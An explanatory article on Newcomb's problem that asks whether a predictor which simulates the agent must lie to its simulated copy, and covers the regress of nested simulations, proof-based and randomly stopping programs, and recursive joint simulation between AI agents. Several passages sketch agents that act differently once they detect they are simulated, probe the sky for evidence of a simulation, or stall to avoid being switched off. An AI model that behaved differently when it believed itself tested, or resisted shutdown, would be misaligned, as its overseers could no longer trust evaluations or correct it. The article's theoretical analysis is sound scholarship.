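# Whether a predictor's simulated copies can be told the truth in Newcomb's problem, and what this means for fairness

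## Newcomb's problem and predictors that simulate

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. A being that is very good at predicting choices has already guessed which of them the agent will take. Depending on that guess, it has either put a large sum into one of the boxes or left that box empty. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have argued ever since about which choice is rational.

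Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually say little about how the predictor makes its prediction. The method matters because one way to predict what someone will do is to simulate her and watch. The simulated agent then has to face the same boxes and hear the same explanation as the real one, and parts of that explanation may be false for the simulated agent. This leads to disputes about whether a predictor can simulate an agent without lying to the simulation, and whether the problem is still a fair test when some agents can tell that they are not simulated and others can't.

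### The two boxes

The visible box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the choice the predictor, whom much of the literature calls Omega, forecasts it. If the predictor foresees one-boxing, it puts the million in the opaque box, and if it foresees two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is almost always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the four possible outcomes:

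| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Tossing a coin doesn't help the agent in the version that Nozick restated for Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), because the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide at random.

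The causal argument for taking both boxes is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does will change that. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the box and has agreed to signal which choice pays better. She would signal "take both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it.

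The evidential argument favors taking one box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the box is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

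People tend to find one of these arguments obvious and the other silly, but they disagree about which. When Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers, he found 89 in favour of one box and 37 in favour of both. Most of the other letter writers thought the set-up was impossible or inconsistent. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, more chose two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

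### Which theories take one box

Each argument has a general theory of choice behind it. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In a version from 1981 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent considers every hypothesis K about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts, and values an act A at

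$$EU(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, U(K \wedge A).$$

The weights P(K) are the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are in effect that the million is there whatever she does and that it is missing whatever she does, so the sum is always $1,000 higher for two-boxing. CDT agents know that they will usually leave with only $1,000. They usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, but one-boxers dispute this.

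Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. They weight each possible state S of the world by its probability conditional on the act, P(S | A). This gives the expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so they one-box. But an act can be evidence of something bad that it does nothing to cause. In a standard example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent (on the usual formulation) still refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. EDT agents can also end up worse off by gaining information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless she pays £100,000. Schwarz points out that by EDT she ought to pay, because once she had seen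 the contents she would take both boxes in either case, and a good predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty.

The third family, the logical decision theories, took shape largely in forum posts of 2009. These theories treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second displays, although no signal has passed between them. He concludes that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation", a view he calls timeless decision theory (TDT). Wei Dai (2009) had proposed something close to it shortly before,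 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is an AI with source code S and an input X, which represents everything it remembers and perceives. When it chooses an output, it chooses the result that every program gets from running S, or any logically equivalent code, on X. The agent does not rule out possibilities and rescale the remaining probabilities as it observes things, which is why the theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT).

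Functional decision theory (FDT), from the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most explicit of the three. They write the rule for CDT and the rule for FDT in nearly the same form:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

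Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her map of what depends on what, x for what she has observed and V for the value of the outcome. The operator *do* sets one item on the map and changes only the items that depend on it. A CDT agent sets her physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function. Both her act and the prediction depend on that output, so she calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. But she smokes in the lesion case, because a lesion does not model her reasoning.

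Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct the map G in general, since it has to specify what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. Instead of the formulation above, they prefer one in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem as stated so far, but it can matter once different instances of the agent may observe different things.

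### Prediction by simulation

Nozick did not specify how the predictor works. In his 1974 restatement, he suggests that it might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of psychology. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) describes later versions with genies, aliens and a supercomputer that scans minds. Other versions give only the predictor's track record. The narrator of Leslie (1991) has played the game twenty thousand times against a "Professor Laplace", who has never been wrong. This record is an excellent reason to trust the professor's next prediction, but it doesn't explain how he makes it.

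*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the classic account of prediction by simulation. Lewis reduces the problem to three conditions. First, an agent is offered a thousand dollars, which they can take or leave. Second, the agent may also get a million, but their present choice has no causal influence on whether they get it. Third, they get the million if and only if some process that could serve to predict their choice yields the result that they leave the thousand. The process may run before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice doesn't affect it, and nobody needs to form a belief about the agent from the result. Lewis calls simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence". The simulator makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and sees whether it takes its thousand.

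For Lewis, a replica can be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as something in it corresponds to whatever matters for the choice. The replica doesn't have to be a good one either. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the evidential calculation favours leaving the thousand when the average estimated reliability of the process exceeds (1 + r)/2. With these payoffs that is 0.5005, barely above chance. Another human being in the same position might well be that reliable, which is how Lewis connects Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which two separated people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis himself would take the thousand however exact the replica was, because its choice does not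 depend causally on his.

A predictor has other ways to work. It could go by statistics, and note that most people of the agent's age and education take both boxes. It could go by character, as an old friend might. It could also analyse the agent's program, or just her principles, and deduce the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor that does this to a CDT agent: the reasoning that leads to two-boxing is short, the predictor can follow it as well as anyone, and so it leaves the box empty. (In his 2009 post Yudkowsky distinguishes such abstract reasoning about a computation from simulating it exactly, and counts the former among the things that TDT did not yet handle well.)

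For an FDT agent, simulation and deduction are much the same, because in both cases the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. A forecast based on her age and education looks more like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Simulation differs from prediction by statistics, character or deduction because the predictor gets its answer by having someone make the choice, so two agents face the boxes instead of one.

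### The original and the copy

The original is the agent who faces the boxes outside any simulation and gets paid. The copy is the simulated agent whose choice the predictor observes to decide how to fill the original's boxes. If the copy is only marks on paper, it may be odd to say it has any view of its own situation. But if the simulation is detailed enough for the copy to have beliefs and reason from them as the original does, each can wonder which of the two it is.

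This is a case of self-locating uncertainty, also called indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world is like. For example, suppose two patients with amnesia wake up in identical hospital rooms, one on the second floor and one on the third. Each finds by her bed an accurate account of the whole building, including the name and life story of the patient on each floor. Each can learn everything in the account and still not know which of the two patients she is.

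If an agent knows that the predictor simulates her, she knows that there is an original and a copy. If the simulation is accurate, both have the same memories and see the same two boxes, so she can't tell which one she is by looking around.

The copy must also receive the same announcement as the original, meaning everything the agent is told about its situation before it chooses. The announcement is part of the predicament that Lewis's replica has to share, so the predictor cannot simply omit it or reword it for the copy. In Dai's terms, the procedure S is certain to return the same output only when it receives the same input X. A copy that was told something different might choose differently, which would make its choice a less reliable predictor of the original's.

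In most tellings, the predictor says, "I have already filled the boxes." A predictor that simulates runs the copy, watches what it chooses, fills the boxes accordingly and then speaks to the original, for whom the sentence is true. But the copy heard the same sentence earlier, when the predictor still needed the copy's choice to decide whether to put in the million. The forum primer *Decision Theories* (2012) describes Omega as honest as well as very smart. If an honest predictor simulates, it has to give both agents the same announcement, which may not be true for the copy.

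## What the original and the copy can both be truthfully told

Much of the argument about honest predictors took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision theory. A short post there, *Omega lies*, argues that a predictor everyone agrees is completely trustworthy lies if it predicts by simulation, because it tells the copy "I have already made my decision" before it has made one. According to the post, the usual arguments only work because the copy believes this lie. The post makes a milder charge against predictors that don't simulate anybody. They lie to no one, but they estimate how the agent would react to false information that she would believe because she trusted its source. The post's author didn't think any of this changed much, and one commenter called it "mere verbal nitpicking". Other commenters tried to show that the predictor doesn't lie at all, which is harder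 than it looks.

### Whether anybody hears a lie

The simplest defence is that the predictor doesn't have to simulate the player, because people can often tell what a program will do without running it. One commenter wrote a function that does a lot of pointless arithmetic and then always returns 42, so a programmer who reads it knows the answer at once. An opponent replied that the programmer has discarded the parts that don't matter and run the rest in her head. A choice between one box and two draws on much of a person's mind, so a perfect predictor would have to simulate most of that person's mind.

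Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, takes a similar view. His agent decides by counting the letters in some childhood memories, and takes one box because the total is odd. Aaronson calls this prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably make it could predict everything else about you. He concludes that such a predictor must be running a copy of you. Some commenters objected that a question with only two possible answers may not need a detailed model, just as you don't need one to know that a cannonball flying east over open ground will land east of where it started. *Notes on can you control the past* takes a position in between, that the predictor can reason about the agent's decision algorithm without simulating her in full, but working out the algorithm's result still counts as running it in the sense that matters for her choice.

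A predictor can lie to what it runs only if that thing has beliefs. Lewis allowed beads on an abacus as a replica, and beads have no beliefs. One commenter under *Omega lies* wrote that the predictor has to do "the functional equivalent of lying", because it must trace what the agent's procedure returns after an untrue statement, but that we may be unable to say whether anything in the simulation is aware of the lie. So a predictor that uses only deduction or a crude model may well not be lying. This defence doesn't apply to a predictor whose copies are detailed enough to wonder whether they are the original or the copy.

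The milder charge, that estimating the agent's reaction involves a lie, seems weak. One reply points out that estimating what would happen in a hypothetical situation is hardly a lie. In the situation the predictor considers, the boxes already have their contents. Another commenter asks whether your belief that the sky is green would be true in a counterfactual world with a green sky. It would be. Likewise, the predictor is considering how the agent would react to a true statement in a situation that hasn't come about yet.

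A more ambitious defence is that the statement is true even for a copy with beliefs. If the copy is enough of a person to be lied to, the argument goes, then its world is real enough for statements about it to be true. The commenter who raised this was discussing a related problem with a coin toss, and said that the predictor is "simply talking about a different coin". The same reasoning applies if the predictor puts simulated money into simulated boxes, lets the copy in, and says "I have already filled the boxes." For the copy, "the boxes" means the ones in front of it, just as "here" means a different place for each speaker.

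This makes the past tense accurate, but the predictor also says that it filled the boxes according to its forecast of the hearer's choice. For the copy's boxes, that is true only if the predictor had already forecast the copy's choice, perhaps with another copy, which could start a regress. The predictor also promises that the agent can keep what she takes. One commenter suggested keeping this promise by paying the copy in simulated dollars, which are easy to create, but conceded that the predictor might be lying by omission if it doesn't mention that the simulation will end. Another thought that a copy that got real value from its winnings would face a different problem.

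### Rules, times and particular facts

Not every statement in an announcement causes trouble. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the agent learns what the visible box holds, what she may take, under what condition the opaque box contains the million, and that the predictor has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Statements like these can be general rules, statements about time or identity, or particular facts.

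The original and the copy can both be truthfully told general rules that describe the whole arrangement without referring to the listener. Two examples are "the original's opaque box gets the million if and only if the copy one-boxes" and "the original keeps whatever is in the boxes it takes." The rules can also include the order of events: the predictor runs the copy, then fills the boxes, then speaks to the original.

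Statements about time or identity can imply that the hearer is the original or the copy. "I have already decided" and "you are not a simulation" are true for the original and false for the copy. So is "you will keep the money", unless the predictor pays copies too. If "the boxes" means the original's boxes, "I have already filled the boxes" adds only one claim to the rule about the order of events: that the hearer comes after the boxes are filled, which is false for the copy.

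For particular facts, such as what a box holds or how a coin fell, it matters whether the fact was settled before the predictor ran the copy. The visible box holds $1,000 in any case, so the predictor can truthfully tell both the original and the copy that it does. But it can't honestly tell the copy that the opaque box holds the million, because the copy's choice determines whether the predictor puts the money there. If the predictor tossed a coin before running the copy, it can truthfully tell both how the coin fell, unless it needs to know how the agent would react to the other result, as it does in some well-known variants of the problem.

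In the table below, the boxes are always the original's.

| Statement | When the original hears it | When the copy hears it |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box gets the million if and only if the copy one-boxes | True | True |
| The predictor fills the boxes after the copy chooses and before the original does | True | True |
| I have already filled the boxes | True | False |
| You are not a simulation | True | False |
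| The visible box holds $1,000 | True | True, if the predictor put the money there beforehand |
| The opaque box holds $1,000,000 | True if the copy one-boxed | Not yet true, and the copy's choice decides whether it will be |

### Why the predictor can't have everything

It might seem that the predictor could just drop the false statements when it speaks to the copy. To see what that would cost, take a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice on the same input. Her input x is everything she perceives, remembers and hears, and D(x) is her choice. The predictor observes D(x_copy), but what it needs to know is D(x_original). If the two inputs are the same, then

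$$D(x_{\text{copy}}) = D(x_{\text{original}})$$

however she reasons. If the inputs differ, the two choices may still agree, but nothing guarantees it.

The copy's inputs can differ from the original's, but only in ways that don't affect that particular agent's choice. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong thread about predictors that simulate an agent who follows TDT, one commenter asks what the original could know that the copies don't: "The color of the walls? Memories of your childhood?" Most agents would choose the same way whatever the colour of the walls, so the predictor could get that wrong. But Aaronson's agent counts the letters in its childhood memories, so the predictor would have to get those right.

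Now suppose that the input includes something that rules out being the copy, and that this affects her choice. Then the copy must receive it as well. But the copy is the copy, so for the copy something in the input is false. This means that the following can't all hold:

- The original and the copy receive the same input in every respect that affects the choice.
- Everything in the input is true for whoever receives it.
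- The input rules out being the copy, and this makes a difference to the agent's choice.

The last clause is there because some agents would choose the same way whether they were the original or the copy. If someone would take one box either way, the predictor can truthfully tell each of the two which one it is and still predict correctly. But the predictor would need to know this about her in advance, and that is most of what it ran the simulation to find out.

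Any two of these three conditions can hold together, but not all three: the original and the copy receive the same input, that input implies that whoever receives it is not the copy, and the copy is told only the truth. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the first two hold, so the predictor lies to the copy.

If the predictor tells the copy and the original the truth and lets each know which one she is, its prediction is no longer guaranteed to be correct. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* wrote a one-line program that takes only the opaque box if it is in a simulation and both boxes otherwise. The predictor watches the copy take one box and puts the million in, and the original leaves with $1,001,000. Another commenter made the same point about a "General Thud", who needs the money for his army and does best to one-box inside the predictor and two-box outside it.

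The predictor can also give both agents the same input and keep all of it true, but then it can't tell the original that it is the original.

The agent might try to find out for herself whether she is the copy. The commenter with the one-line program suggested comparing star maps with historical records, checking the positions of planets and satellites, or measuring how often cosmic rays flip bits in a computer's memory. The predictor could defeat these tests by simulating a convincing sky. But if the copy sees a false sky and concludes that it is outside the simulation, it is deceived just as much as if the predictor had told it so. The condition about truth therefore has to cover what the predictor shows the agent as well as what it says. A reply noted that the usual set-up avoids this problem by putting the agent in a sealed room with no view of the stars.

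None of this applies if the predictor deduces the choice without making a copy. It can then truthfully tell the original "you are not a simulation." But the original would have only the predictor's word for it, and if the predictor did simulate her, the copy would hear the same assurance.

### Distrusting a predictor that lies to copies

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, explains that these problems make the predictor honest so that the agent can be certain of the rules. If she had to guess the predictor's motives, it would be hard to tell whether a bad result came from her decision theory or from those guesses. A predictor that lies to copies may bring that uncertainty back.

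In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one commenter says they thought the predictor was allowed to lie to simulations. Another objects that, if it is, you can't know that it isn't lying to you unless you know that you aren't a simulation. And if you did know that, you might choose differently from the copy, and the prediction might fail. The same commenter adds that an agent who ignored everything the predictor said would obviously take both boxes. Someone else asks why such an agent would expect to find any money at all, and whether she might as well take no boxes. The reply is that she may as well look inside, as long as she trusts the predictor enough to believe that neither box will kill her.

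The predictor's record of truthfulness is good evidence only that it is honest with originals. The thread's first post describes a predictor "who experience has shown is always truthful", but its author later pointed out that this experience comes from people outside simulations, none of whom knows what the predictor says to its copies. The copy remembers the same record as the original, so the record doesn't help an agent who can't tell which she is.

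Still, an agent who knows the predictor's policy needn't distrust it much. Suppose she knows that it always tells the original the truth and repeats the same words to the copy. Then everything she hears is true of the original, whichever of the two she is. When she hears "I have already filled the boxes", she can conclude that the boxes are filled before the original hears this, but not that she is the original. She can still trust the rules, and the lie leaves her knowing about as much as if the predictor had said "you may be my copy." If she doesn't know the policy, the rule about the million may, for all she knows, be part of some test, and then it isn't clear what problem she is facing.

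This also casts doubt on the claim in *Omega lies* that the arguments only work because the copy believes the lie. The logical decision theories' argument for one-boxing depends on the rule that connects the original's box with the copy's choice, and that rule is true for both agents. The argument doesn't depend on the word "already". If any argument does, it is the causal argument for taking both boxes, because an agent who may be the copy can't be sure that her choice comes too late to affect what goes into the box.

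### Wordings that are true for both

To avoid lying, a predictor has to leave out anything that tells the agent whether she is the original or the copy. A commenter under *Omega lies* proposed that it say "Either I am simulating you to gauge your response, or this is reality", and add that if this is reality, it has already predicted her response. Commenters in the 2012 thread suggested similar wordings, including the disclaimer "You may be one of my simulations. But if not, then...", followed by the usual description. These wordings are true whichever agent hears them. The first half of the either-or statement holds for the copy and the second half for the original, while the description after the disclaimer applies only if the hearer is not a simulation. In one of the longer versions, the predictor also says that if the hearer is a simulation, it will present the problem to the real agent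 afterwards, which it must then do to stay honest.

The commenter who proposed the either-or wording thought that the problem would be "essentially the same". It is for some agents, such as an FDT agent who cares only about the original's winnings and whose copy is exact. She one-boxes for the same reason as before. The problem does change for a CDT agent, because she can no longer assume that she can't influence the box's contents. Another commenter said that even a CDT agent would now get the right answer if she cared about her copies.

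What the copy wants for itself also matters. In one reply, the agent puts at least a 50% chance on being a simulation that the predictor will switch off as soon as it has her answer. She might then care more about withholding the answer than about the million. Someone else proposed stipulating that the copy gets no money whatever it chooses, so that it has no winnings to consider, but an agent who wants to go on existing would still have a reason to stall.

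The most thorough proposal in *Problematic Problems for TDT* is for the predictor to describe all the roles in the third person. The predictor says, "You are participating in a game that involves simulated agents", adds that the hearer may or may not be one of them, and then lists who does what. The list can be complete without telling the hearer which agent she is, like the hospital account that the two amnesiac patients read. If the list is true, the whole statement is true for both agents.

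This wording leaves the agent as unsure of her identity as the either-or wording does, but it lets the predictor also tell her how many copies there are, whom it pays, and what happens to a copy once it has chosen. This answers another complaint in the thread, that an always truthful predictor must either reward its simulations or leave the original knowing something that they don't. "The predictor pays only the original" is true whether the original or a copy hears it, and neither learns from it whether she will be paid. The list might still reveal which one she is if it describes the copy in enough detail. If the predictor tells her that the copy follows a particular decision theory, and she knows that she doesn't follow it, she can rule out being the copy without anyone having lied to her. In that case the simulation isn't a copy of her, and the predictor can't count on the two making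 the same choice.

The predictor could also publish its error rates without describing its method. One commenter under *Omega lies* imagines that everyone knows the chance that a one-boxer leaves empty-handed and the chance that a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. The commenter argues that nobody is lied to, because the information is public, and that the problem should approach Newcomb's original problem as both chances shrink towards zero. If the figures describe originals, they are true for both the original and the copy. Agents who take themselves to be players still have their usual arguments, EDT agents for one-boxing and CDT agents for two-boxing, so this wording changes the problem less than the others do. But a copy that took itself to be a player would be wrong, so the predictor can mislead it without saying anything false.

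Another commenter in *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that the predictor describe what the boxes hold as "exactly as if I'd presented this problem" to someone who follows TDT. If the predictor deduces its answer, this is true for the only agent there is, and since it doesn't mention a simulation, it gives her little reason to think she might be in one. If the predictor runs a copy, the statement is not yet true when the copy hears it, because the boxes don't have those contents yet. The predictor would have to say that the boxes will have those contents by the time the original chooses.

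The original poster thought that the predictor might instead simulate an agent who decides as if it had just heard the problem, without telling it anything. The predictor would then never say anything false to the copy. But if the copy has beliefs at all, it would still believe something false, because it would remember somebody speaking to it when nobody had. Another commenter doubted that the predictor could truthfully make the "as if" statement. The phrase "this problem" refers to a problem whose description already includes the statement about the boxes, and the commenter didn't know whether such a self-referential description has a solution.

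## Whether "I simulated this very problem" requires endless simulations

In some versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor also announces its method: "Before you came in, I ran a simulation of you facing this very problem." If the predictor never lies, this has to be true for the copy as well, so an earlier simulation must have run before the copy came in. That simulation contained another copy, who heard the same sentence, and so on. A LessWrong commenter concluded in 2012 that a truthful predictor who says this must have run infinitely many simulations. Another replied that nobody can have done that, and wondered whether the whole thought experiment was therefore impossible. They soon had second thoughts, because the same argument seemed to count against the original Newcomb's problem. (In the original, as a third person pointed out, nobody says that the predictor simulates anything.)

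Call the original level 0, its copy level 1, that copy's copy level 2, and so on. The announcement at level k is true only if a simulation at level k + 1 ran first. If the predictor makes the same announcement at every level and it is always true, every level requires another, so there is no last level. If there is a last level, the announcement made there is false. An endless chain would require endless computation, and no simulation in it could finish first, because each can finish only after the one at the next level has finished. The either-or wordings avoid the regress because "or you are such a simulation yourself" is true for the innermost copy without any further level.

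Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, go further and argue that the circumstances that are supposed to define Newcomb's problem generate a regress of their own, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution. Their argument would apply to every version, including those in which the predictor says nothing about simulations. But if someone can write a version as a program that finishes running, that version at least seems well-formed.

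### Stopping once the copy has chosen

The predictor only needs to know what the copy chooses. It can show the copy two closed boxes, make the announcement, note the choice and end the simulation. The copy can't see into the opaque box, so what is inside can't affect its choice. The predictor therefore doesn't need a second copy to work out what to put in the first copy's box.

The predictor can run just one simulation and predict just as well, but then the copy is falsely told that a simulation has already run. Nesting more copies doesn't help much. If there are ten, the original and the first nine copies hear the truth, but the tenth doesn't.

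### Writing the problem as a program

The announcement's reference to itself reminded one commenter in the 2012 discussion of Gödel's work in logic, where you can't just assume that a formal system can talk about itself, but have to construct the sentences that do so. Someone else replied that the problem was well specified, because the agent doesn't learn its own output in advance. Given a program for the agent, this commenter offered to write one for the predictor and the boxes. It could look like this:

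```
PROBLEM(agent):
    text   = "This program describes your situation: "
             + source code of PROBLEM
    guess  = agent(text)              # the copy chooses
    opaque = 1,000,000 if guess is ONE_BOX, otherwise 0
    choice = agent(text)              # the original chooses
    return opaque if choice is ONE_BOX, otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

The program refers to itself when it builds the text, but this doesn't require endless simulations. Writing a program that prints its own source code is a standard exercise, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, assume that every program in their model can read its own source code. The text is a finite description of the problem, and it is true for both the copy and the original. It doesn't say that anyone has already run the program from start to finish.

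The regress comes back if the predictor instead sets *guess* to whatever the agent chooses in a full run of PROBLEM(agent). The program then calls itself before doing anything else, and never finishes.

In the version above, PROBLEM(agent) halts if and only if the agent returns a choice when given this text, because everything else takes a fixed number of steps. Halting is easy to prove for an agent that follows a one-line rule, but no general method can settle it for every possible agent. An agent who decides by running PROBLEM on herself to see what she would win never halts, because that run calls her again, and she starts another. The predictor could set a time limit and treat a missing answer as two-boxing. The program would then always halt, but the forecast might be wrong if the original had longer to think than the copy.

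Agents that reason about each other don't always get stuck in this way. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, although it looks as if each should wait forever for the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

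The same argument works for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it can prove that the agent will one-box, and the agent one-boxes if she can prove that the box is full. Let P be "the agent one-boxes and the box is full". If P is provable, both searches succeed and P is true. The proof system can prove this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the agent gets the million. Each search could also stop at a maximum proof length. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, mentions a result by Andrew Critch that programs of this kind still cooperate if the limits are high enough. This predictor makes no copy that it could lie to. But as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network,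 although a predictor could still run it.

### Stopping at random

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky describes a regress between two agents. Agent A should cooperate if it predicts that agent B will cooperate if B predicts that A will cooperate, and so on, and the same holds for B. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can end the regress if each expects the other to reason the same way, but he didn't know a general way to end it. The same regress arises when two programs each simulate the other and copy its choice, so neither finishes.

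*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids endless simulation. With some small probability e, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and does the same. Each new simulation then has a chance e of ending the chain, so the programs halt with probability 1.

Oesterheld designed this for games between programs. Applied to Newcomb's problem, it gives a predictor that fills the opaque box as follows:

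```
FILL(agent):
    with probability e:
        return FULL
    otherwise:
        copy_box = FILL(agent)
        guess    = agent(text), with copy_box in front of it
        return FULL if guess is ONE_BOX, otherwise EMPTY
```

In the text, the predictor says: "With probability e, I filled the opaque box without simulating anyone. Otherwise, I first simulated you in this same situation, with this same announcement, and put in the million if and only if you took one box there." This announcement is true at every level of simulation. The predictor happened not to simulate anyone for the innermost copy, and just put a simulated million into the box.

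"I have already filled the boxes" is also true at every level, if "the boxes" means the ones in front of the hearer. The predictor only has to have followed the announced rule, which allows it to stop simulating, so it needn't have forecast every copy's choice.

The probability of exactly n nested copies is (1 − e)ⁿe, so the average number is (1 − e)/e. With e = 0.01, the average is 99 copies. About half of all runs have 68 or fewer, and about one in a hundred have 459 or more.

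Now suppose the agent one-boxes with probability q, independently at each level. The original's box is full if the predictor didn't simulate, or if it did and the copy one-boxed, so her expected winnings are

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\big(e + (1-e)\,q\big) + 1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

A consistent one-boxer (q = 1) always gets $1,000,000. If e = 0.01, a consistent two-boxer (q = 0) gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average, the same as against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The one-boxer averages $10,000 more than against that predictor, because this one only makes mistakes in the agent's favour.

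| e | Average number of copies | Consistent one-boxer | Consistent two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | $1,000,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.001 | 999 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |

Of these copies, only the one at level 1 makes a choice that affects the original's box. The copies further down affect only simulated boxes that nobody can see into, and the predictor runs them just to keep its announcement true. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a drawback of Oesterheld's program too, and Filan complained to him that two such programs go back and forth for a long time for no benefit. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could draw the number of levels at random and skip most of the simulating. An honest predictor can't take this shortcut, because if it skipped the lower levels,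 the copy at level 1 could be told that the predictor had followed a procedure it hadn't.

### More than one simulation at a time

Random stopping works because each simulation starts at most one other. In a game with three players, each program may simulate both others. Cooper and colleagues point out that each simulation then starts 2 − 2e new ones on average, or 1.98 if e = 0.01, and call the result a "hydra". The predictor above would have the same problem with an agent who ran FILL herself to guess what was in her box. Each simulated level would call FILL twice, once to fill the copy's box and once as part of the copy's reasoning. With e = 0.01, a call to FILL would finish only about 1% of the time.

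Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the depth in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts how many come before the first one below e. If there are none, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the others, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them, so they always have fewer levels left. The programs then halt with probability 1, however many simulations each one starts. A simulated program can't tell how many levels are above it, so it can't tell that it is simulated.

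In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and a device first lets them watch together a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are real and that neither's choice can influence the other's. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that the original has seen something that the copy hasn't.

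So Kovarik and colleagues give the simulated agents the same device, but 1% of the time it does not run a simulation. An agent may have to act at once or may first see the results of any number of nested simulations. Either way, she cannot tell whether there are further levels above her. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

They prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Cooperation can therefore be stable, for example if both agents cooperate until they see a defection in one of the simulations and defect from then on. Much less fair arrangements can also be stable, as in ordinary repeated games. When an agent is about to choose, the probability that she is n levels below reality is 0.99ⁿ × 0.01, however many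 simulations she has seen, so her chance of being real is 1%. This holds under most, but not all, of the standard ways of assigning such probabilities.

The uncertainty about depth is essential. If the device always ran exactly three levels, agents who had seen all the simulations below them would know that they themselves were real, and would play as if there were no device.

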